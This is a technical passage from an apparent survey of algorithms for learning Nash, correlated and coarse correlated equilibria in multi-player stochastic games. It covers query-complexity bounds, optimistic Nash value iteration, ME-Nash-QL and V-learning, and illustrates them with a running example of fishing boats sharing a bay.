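3. **Show that the end is hard to find.** A query at a corner reveals whether the path visits it and, if so, which corners come before and after. Babichenko proves that for some paths, no combination of following the path and guessing corners is likely to find the end without exponentially many queries.

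Babichenko's main theorem concerns well-supported equilibria, in which players use only actions that are within ε of the best. An ordinary ε-approximate Nash equilibrium also allows a player to choose a very bad action with small probability. *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Cheng and Tang, 2015) extended the result to approximate equilibria by replacing each player with a group that acts by majority vote, so that rare individual mistakes almost never change the group's action. The groups need about log m members, which weakens the lower bound to 2^(c·m/log m) for some constant c > 0. Rubinstein raised the bound to 2^(c·m) and showed that it holds even if a small fraction of the players may be far from a best response.

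These theorems describe how the number of queries grows with the number of players, m, and are little guide to a game with ten players. In Babichenko's result for two actions per player, the lower bound is 2^(m/22,170), which doubles with every 22,170 additional players. With 3,609 actions per player, the bound is 16 · 2^(m/6)/m⁴, which is less than one query for ten players and only reaches one at 150. The results rule out a general method whose number of queries grows polynomially with m, but a particular game with ten boats may still be manageable.

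The two obstacles can occur separately. Babichenko cites a method by Goldberg and Roth that needs only polynomially many queries if the game has a short description. But the method takes exponential computing time, and Rubinstein proves that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of such games is PPAD-hard even with two actions per player. Both obstacles are absent only in special classes of games, such as those in which a common function describes all players' incentives.

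### Why CE and CCE are easier

In a Nash equilibrium, the probability of a joint action is the product of m separate probabilities, so the equilibrium conditions multiply unknowns together. A CE has a single unknown p(a) for each joint action a. In a one-shot game, p is a CE if, for every player i and every pair of actions b and c,

Σ_{a with a_i = b} p(a) · [ r_i(c, a_−i) − r_i(a) ] ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is what player i gains by playing c whenever the recommendation is b. For a CCE, the sum runs over all joint actions, because the player commits to c regardless of the recommendation. These conditions are linear in p, so linear programming can find a p that satisfies them.

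Linearity also means that a coin flip between two CE gives another CE, a property that Nash equilibria do not have. In the two-season bay, a shared coin can choose which boat fishes heavily. If each boat flips its own coin instead, it expects 1.425 but could get 1.45 by always fishing heavily, so the separate flips are not an equilibrium.

For ten boats with five actions each, the linear program for a one-shot game has 9,765,625 unknowns but only 200 incentive conditions for a CE, or 50 for a CCE. Learning through regret removes the need to write down these unknowns, because the resulting equilibrium is a list of the joint actions played.

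*Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (2013) describes how a learner can simulate this process with payoff queries. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each boat uses multiplicative weights, a rule that makes an action more likely if it would have earned more in earlier rounds. Each round takes 41 queries, one for the joint action played and four per boat for its alternative actions. The standard regret bound shows that 760 rounds give a 0.1-approximate CCE with 99% probability. This takes about 31,000 queries, equal to 0.3% of the number of joint actions.

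Some methods need fewer queries. *Logarithmic Query Complexity for Approximate Nash Computation in Large Games* (2016) reports that, for a fixed error and a fixed number of actions, the number of queries needed for an approximate CE grows only like log m. But learners must randomise and accept some error. Chen, Cheng and Tang cite proofs that deterministic methods need exponentially many queries even for an error of 1/2, and that randomised methods need exponentially many for an exact CE.

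### When players see their recommendations

In a game with several steps, the mediator can reveal a player's whole policy before play or reveal it one action at a time as the game proceeds. The timing matters because a recommendation for a later step can contain information that is useful at an earlier one.

| Equilibrium | What a player knows when deciding to deviate | Possible deviation |
|---|---|---|
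| Normal-form CE | The whole policy recommended to them | Any other policy |
| Extensive-form CE | Their recommendations up to the current step | A different action, now or later |
| Normal-form CCE | Only how the mediator chooses recommendations | A policy of their own from the start |

Players with more information have more ways to gain by deviating. Every normal-form CE is therefore an extensive-form CE, and every extensive-form CE is a normal-form CCE. The CE and CCE defined earlier for stochastic games correspond to the extensive-form CE and the normal-form CCE, respectively.

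Suppose player 1 can either leave at the first step and earn 0.6, or stay and earn nothing at that step. If player 1 stays, each player chooses A or B at the second step. If both choose A, player 1 earns 1 and player 2 earns 0.4. If both choose B, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both earn 0. The mediator recommends staying, then flips a fair coin to recommend A or B to both players. Player 1 expects 0.7 from staying, so this is an extensive-form CE. It is not a normal-form CE, because if player 1 saw the whole policy at the start and it recommended B, player 1 would leave rather than stay and earn only 0.4.

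Brown (2022), in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*, notes that backward induction gives an extensive-form CE of a known game if it uses a CE of the one-shot game in each state. The mediator draws recommendations independently for each state and step, so players learn nothing from earlier recommendations about what others will do later.

A normal-form CE is harder to compute because a player can react to a complete policy. In the running example, one boat has 5^200 deterministic Markov policies, or about 6 × 10^139, so treating each policy as an action in a one-shot game is infeasible. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* shows that finding an approximate CE can be PPAD-hard in games with such large strategy sets, even with two players, if the output may list only polynomially many combinations of strategies. The proof requires an error that shrinks as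 the game grows.

*Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in games played on a tree of moves, finding a normal-form CE is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. Finding a normal-form CE is also PPAD-hard, even with two players, if the number of combinations in the CE must be at most quadratic in the size of the game.

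With many players, the extensive-form CE and the normal-form CCE are more practical targets than the normal-form CE. *Fixed Sets* cites an efficient method for finding a normal-form CE when the number of steps is finite and the number of players is fixed. When there are many players, *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) derives the hardness of this problem from one-shot games in which each player has two actions and interacts with at most three others. One way to avoid this hardness is to require only that players cannot gain from a limited set of deviations, and *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for this.

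### Wasteful actions in a CCE

A CCE can recommend actions that no sensible player would choose. Suppose two boats each choose the northern or the southern fishing ground. Each earns 0.9 if they choose the same ground, where they can share a net, and 0.1 otherwise. Each boat can also dump part of its catch, which lowers its earnings by 0.1 and affects nobody else. Dumping is a strictly dominated action, meaning that some other action (here, keeping the catch) is better whatever the other boat does.

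Now suppose a mediator flips a fair coin and tells both boats either to go north and dump fish or to go south and dump fish. A boat that obeys earns 0.8. Under the CCE definition, a boat that wants to keep its catch must also ignore the coin and commit to one ground in advance. It then meets the other boat only half the time and expects 0.5. The scheme is therefore a CCE, even though both boats dump fish every time.

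Aiming for a CE solves this problem. A boat told to "go north and dump" could gain 0.1 by going north and keeping its catch instead, so an exact CE never recommends dumping. In an ε-approximate CE, a boat dumps with probability at most ε/0.1, or 10% for ε = 0.01.

A CE takes more data to learn than a CCE. Song and colleagues prove a bound of H^6 · S · max A_i² / ε² episodes for a CE, leaving out constants and logarithms, and cite one by Jin and colleagues with H^5 instead of H^6. For the ten boats in the running example, the H^5 bound is 50 million episodes, compared with ten million for a CCE.

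### The need for a shared signal

Players can carry out a CE or CCE without a mediator by agreeing on a seed for a random number generator before play. Each boat's computer then generates the same random numbers and uses them to look up its own boat's action, without further communication. The computers must stay synchronised, and each can also work out the other boats' next actions.

That knowledge can undermine the equilibrium. In one example from the two-season bay, a mediator recommends light fishing to both boats with probability 0.2. With probability 0.4 it recommends heavy fishing to the first boat and light fishing to the second, and with probability 0.4 it does the reverse. A boat told to fish lightly infers a 1/3 chance that the other boat is also fishing lightly. It expects 1.37 from obeying and 1.33 from fishing heavily, so it obeys. A boat told to fish heavily knows that the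 other is fishing lightly, so it obeys too.

If a boat can see both recommendations, it will fish heavily whenever both are "light" and earn 1.8 instead of 1.5. A public seed is therefore safe only if every joint action it can select is a Nash equilibrium, as with the fair coin that picks one boat to fish heavily. An operator who controls all the boats can use a public seed for any CE or CCE. Boats with different owners need a mediator they all trust to send private recommendations.

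### Choosing among many equilibria

Low regret does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the game with two fishing grounds, a boat can always expect at least 0.5 by committing to the ground that the other boat visits more often, so the total payoff in a CCE is at least 1. It is exactly 1 if each boat flips its own coin to choose a ground, and reaches its maximum of 1.8 if both always go north.

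The obvious remedy is to look for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In a known one-shot game with two players, a linear program can easily find such a CE or CCE by maximising the total under the same conditions as before. Finding the best Nash equilibrium is hard even with two players. Rubinstein cites a proof by Hazan and Krauthgamer that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium with nearly the best total is as hard as finding a group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random network.

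Later work based the same conclusion on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is roughly that deciding whether a logical formula with n variables can be true takes exponential time in the worst case, even if each clause has at most three variables. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a disproof in October 2026. The conclusion for Nash equilibria loses some of its support but remains plausible, because a polynomial-time method would decide such formulas in about 2^√n steps. The algorithm in the disproof is much slower. Its exponent is proportional to n · (log log n)²/√(log n), according to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

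With many players, finding the best CE or CCE is hard too. Suppose each of m players sets one variable of a logical formula to true or false, and everybody earns 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. If the formula can be made true, the best equilibrium has a total reward of m. Otherwise, every equilibrium has a total reward of 0. Finding the best Nash equilibrium, CE or CCE would therefore also determine whether the formula can be made true, which is an NP-hard problem.

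Players who do not know the game may also have to search through millions of joint actions to find the best equilibrium. Suppose the ten boats all earn 1 at one secret joint action and 0 at every other. A boat can gain by changing its action alone only if the other nine already match the secret joint action. Almost any guess is therefore a Nash equilibrium with a total of 0, but finding the one with a total of 10 takes about 4.9 million queries on average. Running a learning algorithm several times and keeping the result with the highest total may help in more typical games, but here every run would almost certainly end at 0.

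## Estimating the transitions of every joint action

The most direct way to find an equilibrium without knowing the transition probabilities is to try every joint action in every state many times, estimate the probabilities from the results, and solve the estimated game by backward induction. This works for a Nash equilibrium, a CE or a CCE. With two or three players it can need less data than methods designed for many players, but the amount of data it needs grows in proportion to the number of joint actions.

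### Early methods

Even when the transitions are known, each one-shot game that backward induction solves may have several Nash equilibria. *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (Kearns, Mansour and Singh, 2000) proved that any rule for choosing among them leads to a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, as long as both players use the same rule.

The same paper replaces known transitions with draws from a simulator. To choose an action in the current state, the algorithm draws a few next states for every joint action, then does the same from each of those states, and so on until the last step. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of states, which may be infinite, but it grows exponentially with both the number of steps and the number of players. For two boats with five actions each, a single draw per joint action means almost four trillion draws over ten seasons. The players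 must also use the same draws, because small differences between their estimates could lead them to different equilibria.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) does not need the simulator. Its algorithm controls one player in a two-player game whose payoffs always add up to the same amount. The player initially assumes that every joint action in every state leads to the maximum reward at every later step. Once it has observed a joint action in a state enough times, it replaces this assumption for that state and joint action with the observed reward and transition frequencies. The player always follows the policy that guarantees the most reward over the next T steps under its current model.

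As with UCSG, the algorithm for long-run average rewards, this optimism either earns the player good rewards or gives it new information. Because there are only a limited number of joint actions to learn about, the player soon does well at most steps. It also doesn't need a separate exploration phase, which an opponent could spoil by keeping play away from unfamiliar states.

"Soon" here means within a number of steps that is a large polynomial in the size of the game. With rewards between 0 and 1, a joint action counts as known in a state only after about (4 · S · T/ε)³ observations. For S = 20 states, T = 10 and a permitted loss of ε = 0.1 per step, that is 512 billion observations for each joint action in each state.

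### Optimistic Nash value iteration

Liu and colleagues developed a much more economical algorithm, optimistic Nash value iteration, for two-player zero-sum games. Player 1 tries to maximise the total reward and player 2 tries to minimise it. A single program controls both players while they learn. For each state, step and joint action, it keeps an upper and a lower estimate of the total reward from then on. The upper estimates start at H and the lower ones at 0. The program then repeats these steps:

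1. **Count.** Record how often the players have tried each joint action in each state and step, and how often each next state followed. These frequencies are the estimated transition probabilities.
2. **Add a bonus.** Start from the last step and work backwards. For each joint action that the players have tried, set the upper estimate to the reward, plus the estimated average of the next state's upper value, plus a bonus. Compute the lower estimate in the same way from the lower values, but subtract the bonus. Keep both estimates between 0 and H.
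3. **Solve a one-shot game in each state.** Find a CCE of the game in which player 1 maximises the upper estimate and player 2 minimises the lower one. The averages of the two estimates under this CCE are the state's upper and lower values, which the program needs for the step before.
4. **Play.** Follow the resulting policy for one episode, then return to the first step.

At the end, the program selects the policy with the smallest gap between the upper and lower values at the start of the game. Each player receives their own part of this policy and randomises independently from then on.

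Step 3 uses a CCE because finding a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game could be PPAD-hard, a problem that an earlier algorithm, VI-ULCB, had. The one-shot game is not zero-sum because the two players' payoffs come from different estimates. Linear programming finds a CCE quickly, and in a zero-sum game the players' marginal strategies in a CCE form a Nash equilibrium, which is the goal.

When there are more than two players and the rewards are arbitrary, the program keeps an upper and a lower estimate for each player. Step 3 finds a Nash equilibrium, CE or CCE of the one-shot game given by the upper estimates, and the final policy is an approximate equilibrium of the same kind. For the ten boats, the program would have to solve 200 one-shot games before every episode, one for each combination of stock level and season. Each game has 9,765,625 joint actions.

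### Why the bonus makes players explore

The bonus is large for joint actions that the players have rarely tried. After t trials it is roughly H/√t. An average of t observations between 0 and H is likely to be within about that distance of the true mean. With this bonus, the upper estimates are very likely to be at least as high as the true values.

In the two-season bay, suppose the boats already know what happens unless both fish heavily in the first season, which they have never tried. The upper estimate for that joint action is 2 for each boat, the most that anyone can earn in two seasons:

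| Upper estimates for boat 1, boat 2 | Boat 2 light | Boat 2 heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Boat 1 light | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.3, 1.8 |
| Boat 1 heavy | 1.8, 1.3 | 2, 2 |

Heavy fishing now looks best whatever the other boat does, so the only equilibrium is for both boats to fish heavily. They try it and usually ruin the bay. As the number of trials t grows, their average total approaches the true value of 1.1, and the upper estimate approaches 1.1 + 2/√t. After about 100 trials, the upper estimate falls below 1.3, the total for fishing lightly while the other boat fishes heavily, so fishing heavily together is no longer an equilibrium.

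If the boats had instead assumed the worst about untried joint actions, they would never have fished heavily together. That would do no harm here, but they could not know this in advance. If the bay survived heavy fishing by both boats with probability 0.9, each boat would earn 1.9 when both fished heavily. A boat that fished lightly while the other fished heavily could then gain 0.6 by also fishing heavily, so the boats would have settled on strategies that are not an equilibrium.

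### Counting the episodes

The bonuses also determine how many episodes the players need. The gap between the upper and lower values at the start limits how much a player can gain by deviating. Up to a constant factor, this gap is the expected sum of the bonuses the players encounter during an episode. When the gap is large, the players therefore try joint actions with large bonuses, which makes those bonuses smaller.

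A two-player game has S · A · B · H combinations of state, joint action and step, where A and B are the two players' numbers of actions. If the players try one combination n times, its bonuses add up to

H/√1 + H/√2 + … + H/√n ≤ 2H · √n.

In K episodes the players make K · H trials in total. The sum of all bonuses is largest when they spread these trials evenly over the combinations, and it is then at most 2H² · √(S · A · B · K). Dividing by K gives the average per episode, which falls to ε after about

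4 · H^4 · S · A · B / ε² episodes.

The actual analysis must also account for the next state's values being estimated from the same data as the transitions, so that errors in the two can reinforce each other. Multiplying the bonus by √S would allow for this, but it would also multiply the number of episodes by S. Liu and colleagues instead add a second bonus, equal to a small multiple of 1/H times the estimated gap at the next state. Over H steps, this increases the total by only a constant factor. They also base the main bonus on how much the next state's value has varied in the data, which saves a factor of H.

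With both refinements, the proven bound is H^3 · S · A · B / ε² + H^3 · S² · A · B / ε episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. The second term is larger unless ε is below 1/S. For a zero-sum game with two boats, 20 stock levels, ten seasons and ε = 1, the first term is 500,000 episodes and the second is ten million.

Neither refinement carries over to their analysis of games with many players. The bonus there includes the factor √S, and the bound is

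H^4 · S² · A_1 · A_2 · … · A_m / ε² episodes

for a Nash equilibrium, a CE or a CCE. For the ten boats, that is about 39 trillion episodes.

### Drawing equally from every joint action

A simulator makes exploration bonuses unnecessary. The learner draws the same number of next states for every state, step and joint action, and treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Any method for known games can then compute an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues call this the plug-in approach and report that, up to constants and logarithms, H³/ε² draws of each kind suffice for an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium or CCE if ε is at most √H. In total, this takes

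H^4 · S · A_1 · A_2 · … · A_m / ε² samples.

In the running example, the learner makes about 1,000 draws from each of the 1.95 billion distributions. The table compares this method with the multi-player version of optimistic Nash value iteration for different numbers of boats, again with ε = 1. Both are measured in single steps of play.

| Boats | Joint actions | Steps when learning from episodes | Steps with a simulator |
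|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 1 billion | 5 million |
| 3 | 125 | 5 billion | 25 million |
| 5 | 3,125 | 125 billion | 625 million |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 391 trillion | 1.95 trillion |

At a million steps per second, five billion steps take less than an hour and a half, while 391 trillion take more than 12 years. These times leave out the constants in the bounds and the computation of equilibria. The simulator reduces the number of steps in every row by a factor of H · S = 200, but each additional boat still multiplies that number by five.

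### How much data any method needs

For the ten boats, the lower bound of H^3 · S · max A_i / ε² episodes comes to 100,000. Li, Chi and colleagues prove the bound with games in which only the player with the most actions can influence anything, so finding an equilibrium amounts to finding that player's best policy.

Chen and colleagues use a single-player problem to show where the factors come from. A boat earns 1 every season until its engine fails, and nothing afterwards. It can run the engine in five ways. In a ten-season game, most of these cause a failure with probability 0.1 per season, but the best one does so with probability 0.09. The best way can differ from season to season.

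The boat needs about 1,000 trials to tell a failure rate of 9% from one of 10%. In general, the failure rates are about 1/H and differ by ε/H², so the number of trials is roughly

(1/H) / (ε/H²)² = H³/ε².

The boat gets at most one trial per season in each episode. If it cannot identify the best setting, it loses an amount proportional to ε over the whole episode. It has to test all its settings, which adds the factor max A_i. To obtain the factor S, Chen and colleagues combine S/2 separate copies of the problem and start each episode in a random one. What the boat learns about the engine in one copy does not help it in the others.

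This lower bound does not grow with the number of players, and for the ten boats it is about 390 million times smaller than the bound for optimistic Nash value iteration. Chen and colleagues conjecture that it is tight up to logarithmic factors. The conjecture cannot hold for Nash equilibria in general games with many players, since even one-shot games can require exponentially many queries. It is much more plausible for a CCE, because V-learning and Q-FTRL, which learn from each player's own actions, already avoid the product of all the A_i.

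### Reducing the memory

Optimistic Nash value iteration also needs a lot of memory, because it stores an estimated probability for every possible next state after every joint action. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) presents ME-Nash-QL, an algorithm for two-player zero-sum games that avoids this by storing upper and lower estimates of the total reward instead of transition probabilities. After each trial, the algorithm moves the estimates for that joint action slightly towards the reward plus the value of the next state, then discards the observation.

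Updates of this kind usually need more data because they rely on old estimates of the next state's value. ME-Nash-QL reduces this extra need for data by fixing a reference value for each state early on. It then tracks only the difference between the current value and the reference, which varies less than the value itself.

The memory falls from order S² · A · B · H to S · A · B · H. For two boats in the running example, that is about 5,000 numbers instead of 100,000. The number of samples stays at H^4 · S · A · B / ε², the same as for optimistic Nash value iteration, which needs H^3 · S · A · B / ε² episodes of H steps each. The final policies are still Markov policies that the players can follow independently.

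Each bound applies only after a minimum number of samples. This minimum is about S · A · B · H^10 for ME-Nash-QL and S³ · A · B · H^4 for optimistic Nash value iteration, so the new algorithm needs fewer initial samples only if S is larger than H³. With 20 stock levels and ten seasons, it needs five trillion samples before its bound applies, while the older algorithm needs two billion. Li, Jiao and colleagues mention Go as a game with enough states, but they count 2^361 of them, too many for any computer to store one number for each.

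ME-Nash-QL also has an extension to many players with arbitrary rewards. It needs H^4 · S · A_1 · A_2 · … · A_m / ε² samples, as few as the plug-in approach, and doesn't require a simulator. For the ten boats, this is still 1.95 trillion samples, and a table with one entry for each state, step and joint action would have 1.95 billion entries.

### When the direct approach is worth its cost

With few players, the number of joint actions can matter less than the number of steps. The bound for V-learning grows like H^5 · max A_i, while the bound for the extension of ME-Nash-QL, converted to episodes, grows like H^3 · A_1 · A_2 · … · A_m. Both are proportional to S/ε². If ε is small enough for these formulas to apply, then for boats with five actions and ten seasons, the direct approach needs a twentieth as many episodes as V-learning with two boats, a quarter as many with three, and 25% more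 with four. The direct approach compares better when games are longer and players have fewer actions.

This advantage disappears if the learner has a simulator. The bound for Q-FTRL then has the same dependence on H but contains the sum of the players' action counts instead of their product. For two boats, the sum is 10 and the product is 25.

Estimated transitions are also useful if the rewards may change. For example, fish prices may change from year to year while the fish stock keeps responding to fishing in the same way. Liu and colleagues give a version of their algorithm that ignores rewards while it explores and always directs play toward the joint actions whose effects are most uncertain. In a two-player zero-sum game, H^4 · S · A · B / ε² episodes are enough to find an approximate Nash equilibrium for any one set of rewards chosen beforehand. Covering N such sets at once multiplies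 that number by only about log N, so preparing for 1,000 possible price lists takes far fewer than 1,000 times as many episodes as preparing for one.

Liu and colleagues prove that any method that explores without knowing the rewards needs at least about H² · S · A · B / ε² episodes in the worst case. A method that needs a number of episodes that depends only on the players' separate action counts, and not on the product A · B, must therefore use the rewards to decide what to explore, and it may have to collect new data when the rewards change.

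## Learning from each player's own actions

Players don't have to try every joint action if each learns only from their own actions and rewards and treats everybody else as part of the environment. But this environment keeps changing because the others are learning too. Fishing heavily at some stock level may earn high rewards for a thousand episodes and low rewards for the next thousand, only because the crews of the other nine boats have changed how they fish.

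Jin and colleagues address this problem with V-learning, which extends an earlier algorithm for two-player zero-sum games to many players. For each state and step, a player stores a value, an estimate of the total reward they can still earn, and runs an adversarial bandit algorithm to choose actions. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of actions and receives feedback only on the action it chose. An adversarial one keeps regret low even if the results follow no fixed distribution.

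In the running example, each boat stores 200 values and runs 200 bandit algorithms with five probabilities each. The ten boats together store 12,000 numbers while they learn, compared with 1.95 billion for a table of joint actions.

### The V-learning update

At the start, every value V_h(s) is H + 1 − h, the most that anyone can earn from step h onwards, and all actions are equally likely. Whenever the game is in state s at step h, each player does the following:

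1. **Act.** Draw an action from the current probabilities for this state and step, then observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. **Count.** Add 1 to the number of visits t to this state at this step.
3. **Update the value.** Move a running estimate Ṽ_h(s) towards the reward plus the next state's value plus a bonus β_t:

Ṽ_h(s) ← (1 − α_t) · Ṽ_h(s) + α_t · [ r + V_{h+1}(s′) + β_t ], with α_t = (H + 1)/(H + t).

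Each player then sets V_h(s) to the smaller of Ṽ_h(s) and H + 1 − h, and updates the probabilities by giving the bandit algorithm the chosen action and its loss, (H − r − V_{h+1}(s′))/H, which lies between 0 and 1.

The bonus is β_t = c · √(H³ · A_i · ι / t), where c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor. It keeps the values optimistic, as in optimistic Nash value iteration, but it depends on how often a state has been visited rather than how often a joint action has been tried. A player never needs to see another player's action or reward. The number of players and the largest number of actions appear only inside the logarithm, so rough upper bounds on them are enough.

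### Three visits to one state

Suppose a boat in the ten-season game reaches season 8 at the same stock level three times. Fishing at levels 1 to 5 earns 0.2 to 1. The table leaves out the bonus to show how the step size works.

| Visit | Fishing level | Reward | Next state's value | Sum | Step size | New value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.600 | 0.74 |
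| 2 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.917 | 2.233 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.846 | 2.121 | 0.79 |

The first step size is 1, so the first update completely replaces the initial value of 3. After the third visit, the value is a weighted average of the three sums, with weights of 1.3%, 14.1% and 84.6% from earliest to latest. Recent visits still count for more after 1,000 visits, when the latest 100 carry about 68% of the weight.

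Recent visits deserve more weight because they use better estimates of the next state's value. An error in one of these estimates affects the current state's value at every later visit until newer observations outweigh it. With this step size, the weights that a single visit receives over all later updates add up to 1 + 1/H, so errors can grow by a factor of at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is less than 2.72, over H steps. With a plain average, this sum would grow with the logarithm of the number of visits, and by the same argument errors could grow by a factor of that size at every step.

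With the bonus, the boat would still have a value of 3, the maximum for season 8, because the bonus at the third visit is about 41 if c and ι are both 1.

### How the bandit algorithm chooses actions

V-learning works with any adversarial bandit algorithm that has a suitable regret guarantee. Jin and colleagues use follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), which gradually shifts probability toward actions with low estimated losses.

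The player observes a loss only for the chosen action. If p was the probability of choosing it, the player estimates its loss as

observed loss / (p + γ_t)

and the loss of every other action as 0. Dividing by p compensates for the fact that the player rarely observes unlikely actions, and γ_t prevents the estimate from becoming huge when p is tiny. The new probability of each action b is proportional to

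exp( −(η_t / w_t) · Σ_j w_j · estimated loss of b at visit j ).

Both η_t and γ_t equal √(H · log A_i / (A_i · t)), and the weights w_j are proportional to those in the value update. For the first three visits, the weights w_j are 1, 11 and 66.

In the example, the probability of fishing at level 3 falls from 20% to 11% after the first visit. The second visit lowers the probability of level 5 from 22% to 12%, while level 3 recovers to 21% because its loss now has little weight. The third visit lowers the probability of level 2 from 22% to 12%. At this stage, any action becomes less likely once the boat has tried it, because losses are never negative. The differences between actions show only after many more visits.

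FTRL guarantees that, after t visits, the weighted average loss exceeds that of the best single action by at most about √(H · A_i / t), ignoring constants and logarithms. This gap, the regret, must use the same weights as the value update because the player needs to compare the stored value with what a fixed action would have earned over the same visits. The weights make the bound larger than the one for ordinary average regret by a factor of √H, since only the most recent visits, roughly 1/H of the total, carry much weight.

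### From low regret in each state to a CCE

After K episodes, the players combine their old policies into one joint policy. At each step, a shared random number selects an earlier episode, and every player follows their policy from that episode. The proof that the joint policy is an approximate CCE compares the reward a player can get by deviating from it with the reward they get by following it. A denotes the largest number of actions that any player has.

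1. **Regret in one state.** Multiplying the loss by H turns it back into reward. In each state and step, no fixed action would therefore have earned more than about √(H³ · A / t) extra on average, given how the others acted and what value the player assigned to the next state.
2. **An upper bound on deviating.** The bonus is large enough to cover both this regret and the randomness of the observations. Working back from the last step, Jin and colleagues show that a player's value is very likely to be at least as high as what the player could earn with a best response to the others' combined policy.
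3. **A lower bound on obeying.** Subtracting the bonuses instead of adding them gives a value that is very likely to be no higher than what the player earns by following the combined policy. This lower value appears only in the proof, and the players never compute it.
4. **The gap.** A player can gain at most the difference between the two values at the start. Up to a constant factor, this difference is the sum of the bonuses along an episode.

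In the second step, a deviating boat might use the states it has seen to work out which episodes the others are replaying. The proof therefore assumes that the boat learns, after each season, which episode the others used. This extra information cannot reduce the boat's best-response earnings, so an upper bound on those earnings with the information also holds without it.

As in optimistic Nash value iteration, the bonuses add up to the most when the players spread their visits evenly, which here means K/S visits to each state at each step. The average per episode is then about √(H⁵ · S · A / K), which falls to ε after

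H⁵ · S · A / ε² episodes.

For the ten boats, that is 100,000 · 20 · 5 = 10 million episodes. Adding ten more boats with five actions each would change only the logarithmic factor. Doubling the number of seasons multiplies the bound by 32, to 320 million, if ε stays at 1. If ε also doubles, so that it stays at a tenth of the maximum total, the bound rises only eightfold.

V-learning's bound has two more factors of H than the general lower bound. Jin and colleagues attribute one to the step size, which single-player Q-learning also uses, and expect that a more precise regret analysis could remove the other. With one player, V-learning is no better than Q-learning, whose bound grows like H⁴.

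### Learning a correlated equilibrium

A CE requires low swap regret, which Jin and colleagues achieve by running one copy of FTRL for each action. The copy for level 4 learns what the boat should choose when level 4 comes up, and each loss it receives is multiplied by the current probability of level 4. The boat then chooses overall probabilities that agree with all the copies.

Suppose a boat has only two actions, light and heavy fishing. The copy for light fishing recommends light with probability 0.9, and the copy for heavy fishing recommends light with probability 0.3. If the boat draws the first copy with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, then follows the recommendation, it fishes lightly with probability 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q). This equals q when q = 0.75, so drawing a copy leads to light fishing as often as drawing an action directly with the same probabilities. The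 regret of the copy for light fishing therefore measures what the boat would gain by changing its action whenever it is told to fish lightly.

This raises the regret in each state from about √(H · A / t) to A · √(H / t), a factor of √A. The number of episodes grows with the square of the regret, so the bound becomes

H⁵ · S · A² / ε² episodes.

For the ten boats, this is 50 million. Doubling the number of seasons raises it to 1.6 billion for the same ε. The output procedure is the same as for a CCE.

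### Results from parallel work

Three groups published versions of V-learning for many players at about the same time. Mao and Başar's version is in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and the numbers in brackets are for the running example.

| Work | Episodes for a CCE | Episodes for a CE |
|---|---|---|
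| Jin and colleagues | H⁵ · S · A / ε² (10 million) | H⁵ · S · A² / ε² (50 million) |
| Song and colleagues | H⁵ · S · A / ε² (10 million) | H⁶ · S · A² / ε² (500 million) |
| Mao and Başar | H⁶ · S · A / ε² (100 million) | no bound |

Mao and Başar use online mirror descent, another adversarial bandit method, instead of FTRL. Song and colleagues use FTRL but reduce swap regret differently. In their algorithm, a player draws one copy of FTRL, draws an action from it, and updates only that copy with the result. Their bonus for a CE is about √H times as large, which explains the extra factor of H in the number of episodes.

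Drawing a single copy also complicates the weighting, because updating a copy requires the weight of the visit at which it will next be drawn, and that visit is not known in advance. Song and colleagues therefore compute probabilities from every copy at each visit, when the current weight is known, and discard those from the copies that the player does not draw.

Stage-based V-learning, a later variant, avoids weighted regret. It divides the visits to each state into stages, each about 1 + 1/H times as long as the last. With ten seasons, a stage of 110 visits would follow one of 100. The player updates the value only at the end of a stage, using a plain average over that stage, and then restarts the bandit algorithm. All visits within a stage count equally, so ordinary regret is enough. A stage contains roughly t/H visits, so the error is about √(H³ · A / t), as in the weighted version.

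### Playing the learned policy

The players follow the combined policy in this way:

1. Draw one of the K training episodes uniformly at random and call its number k.
2. In the current state, look up how many times t the game had been in this state at this step before episode k.
3. Draw one of these t visits, using the weights from the value update, and change k to the episode in which that visit took place.
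4. Each player draws an action from the probabilities they had for this state and step at the start of episode k.
5. In the next state, return to step 2 with the new k.

For example, if the game had reached the state three times at this step during training, the players use their policies from the first visit with probability 1.3%, the second with 14.1% and the third with 84.6%. They have to move back through the training history because each old value estimate relied on the next state's value at that time. To earn the estimated value, they must continue with policies from the same period or earlier.

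The replayed episodes can be quite old by the end of a play. If the game visited every state at a steady rate during training, each draw multiplies the episode number k by 11/12 on average when H = 10. By the tenth season, the players are using policies from an episode whose number is about 42% of the one they drew at the start.

All players must replay the same episode, so they share a random seed before play begins. They observe the same states and therefore have the same visit counts, so they need no further communication. Each player still draws their own action privately. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can use separate seeds and still reach an approximate Nash equilibrium after the same number of episodes.

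As with other public seeds, this is a weakness if the boats have different owners. The CCE guarantee holds if a boat learns after each season which episode the others replayed, but not if it uses the seed and the others' training records to work out their probabilities before acting.

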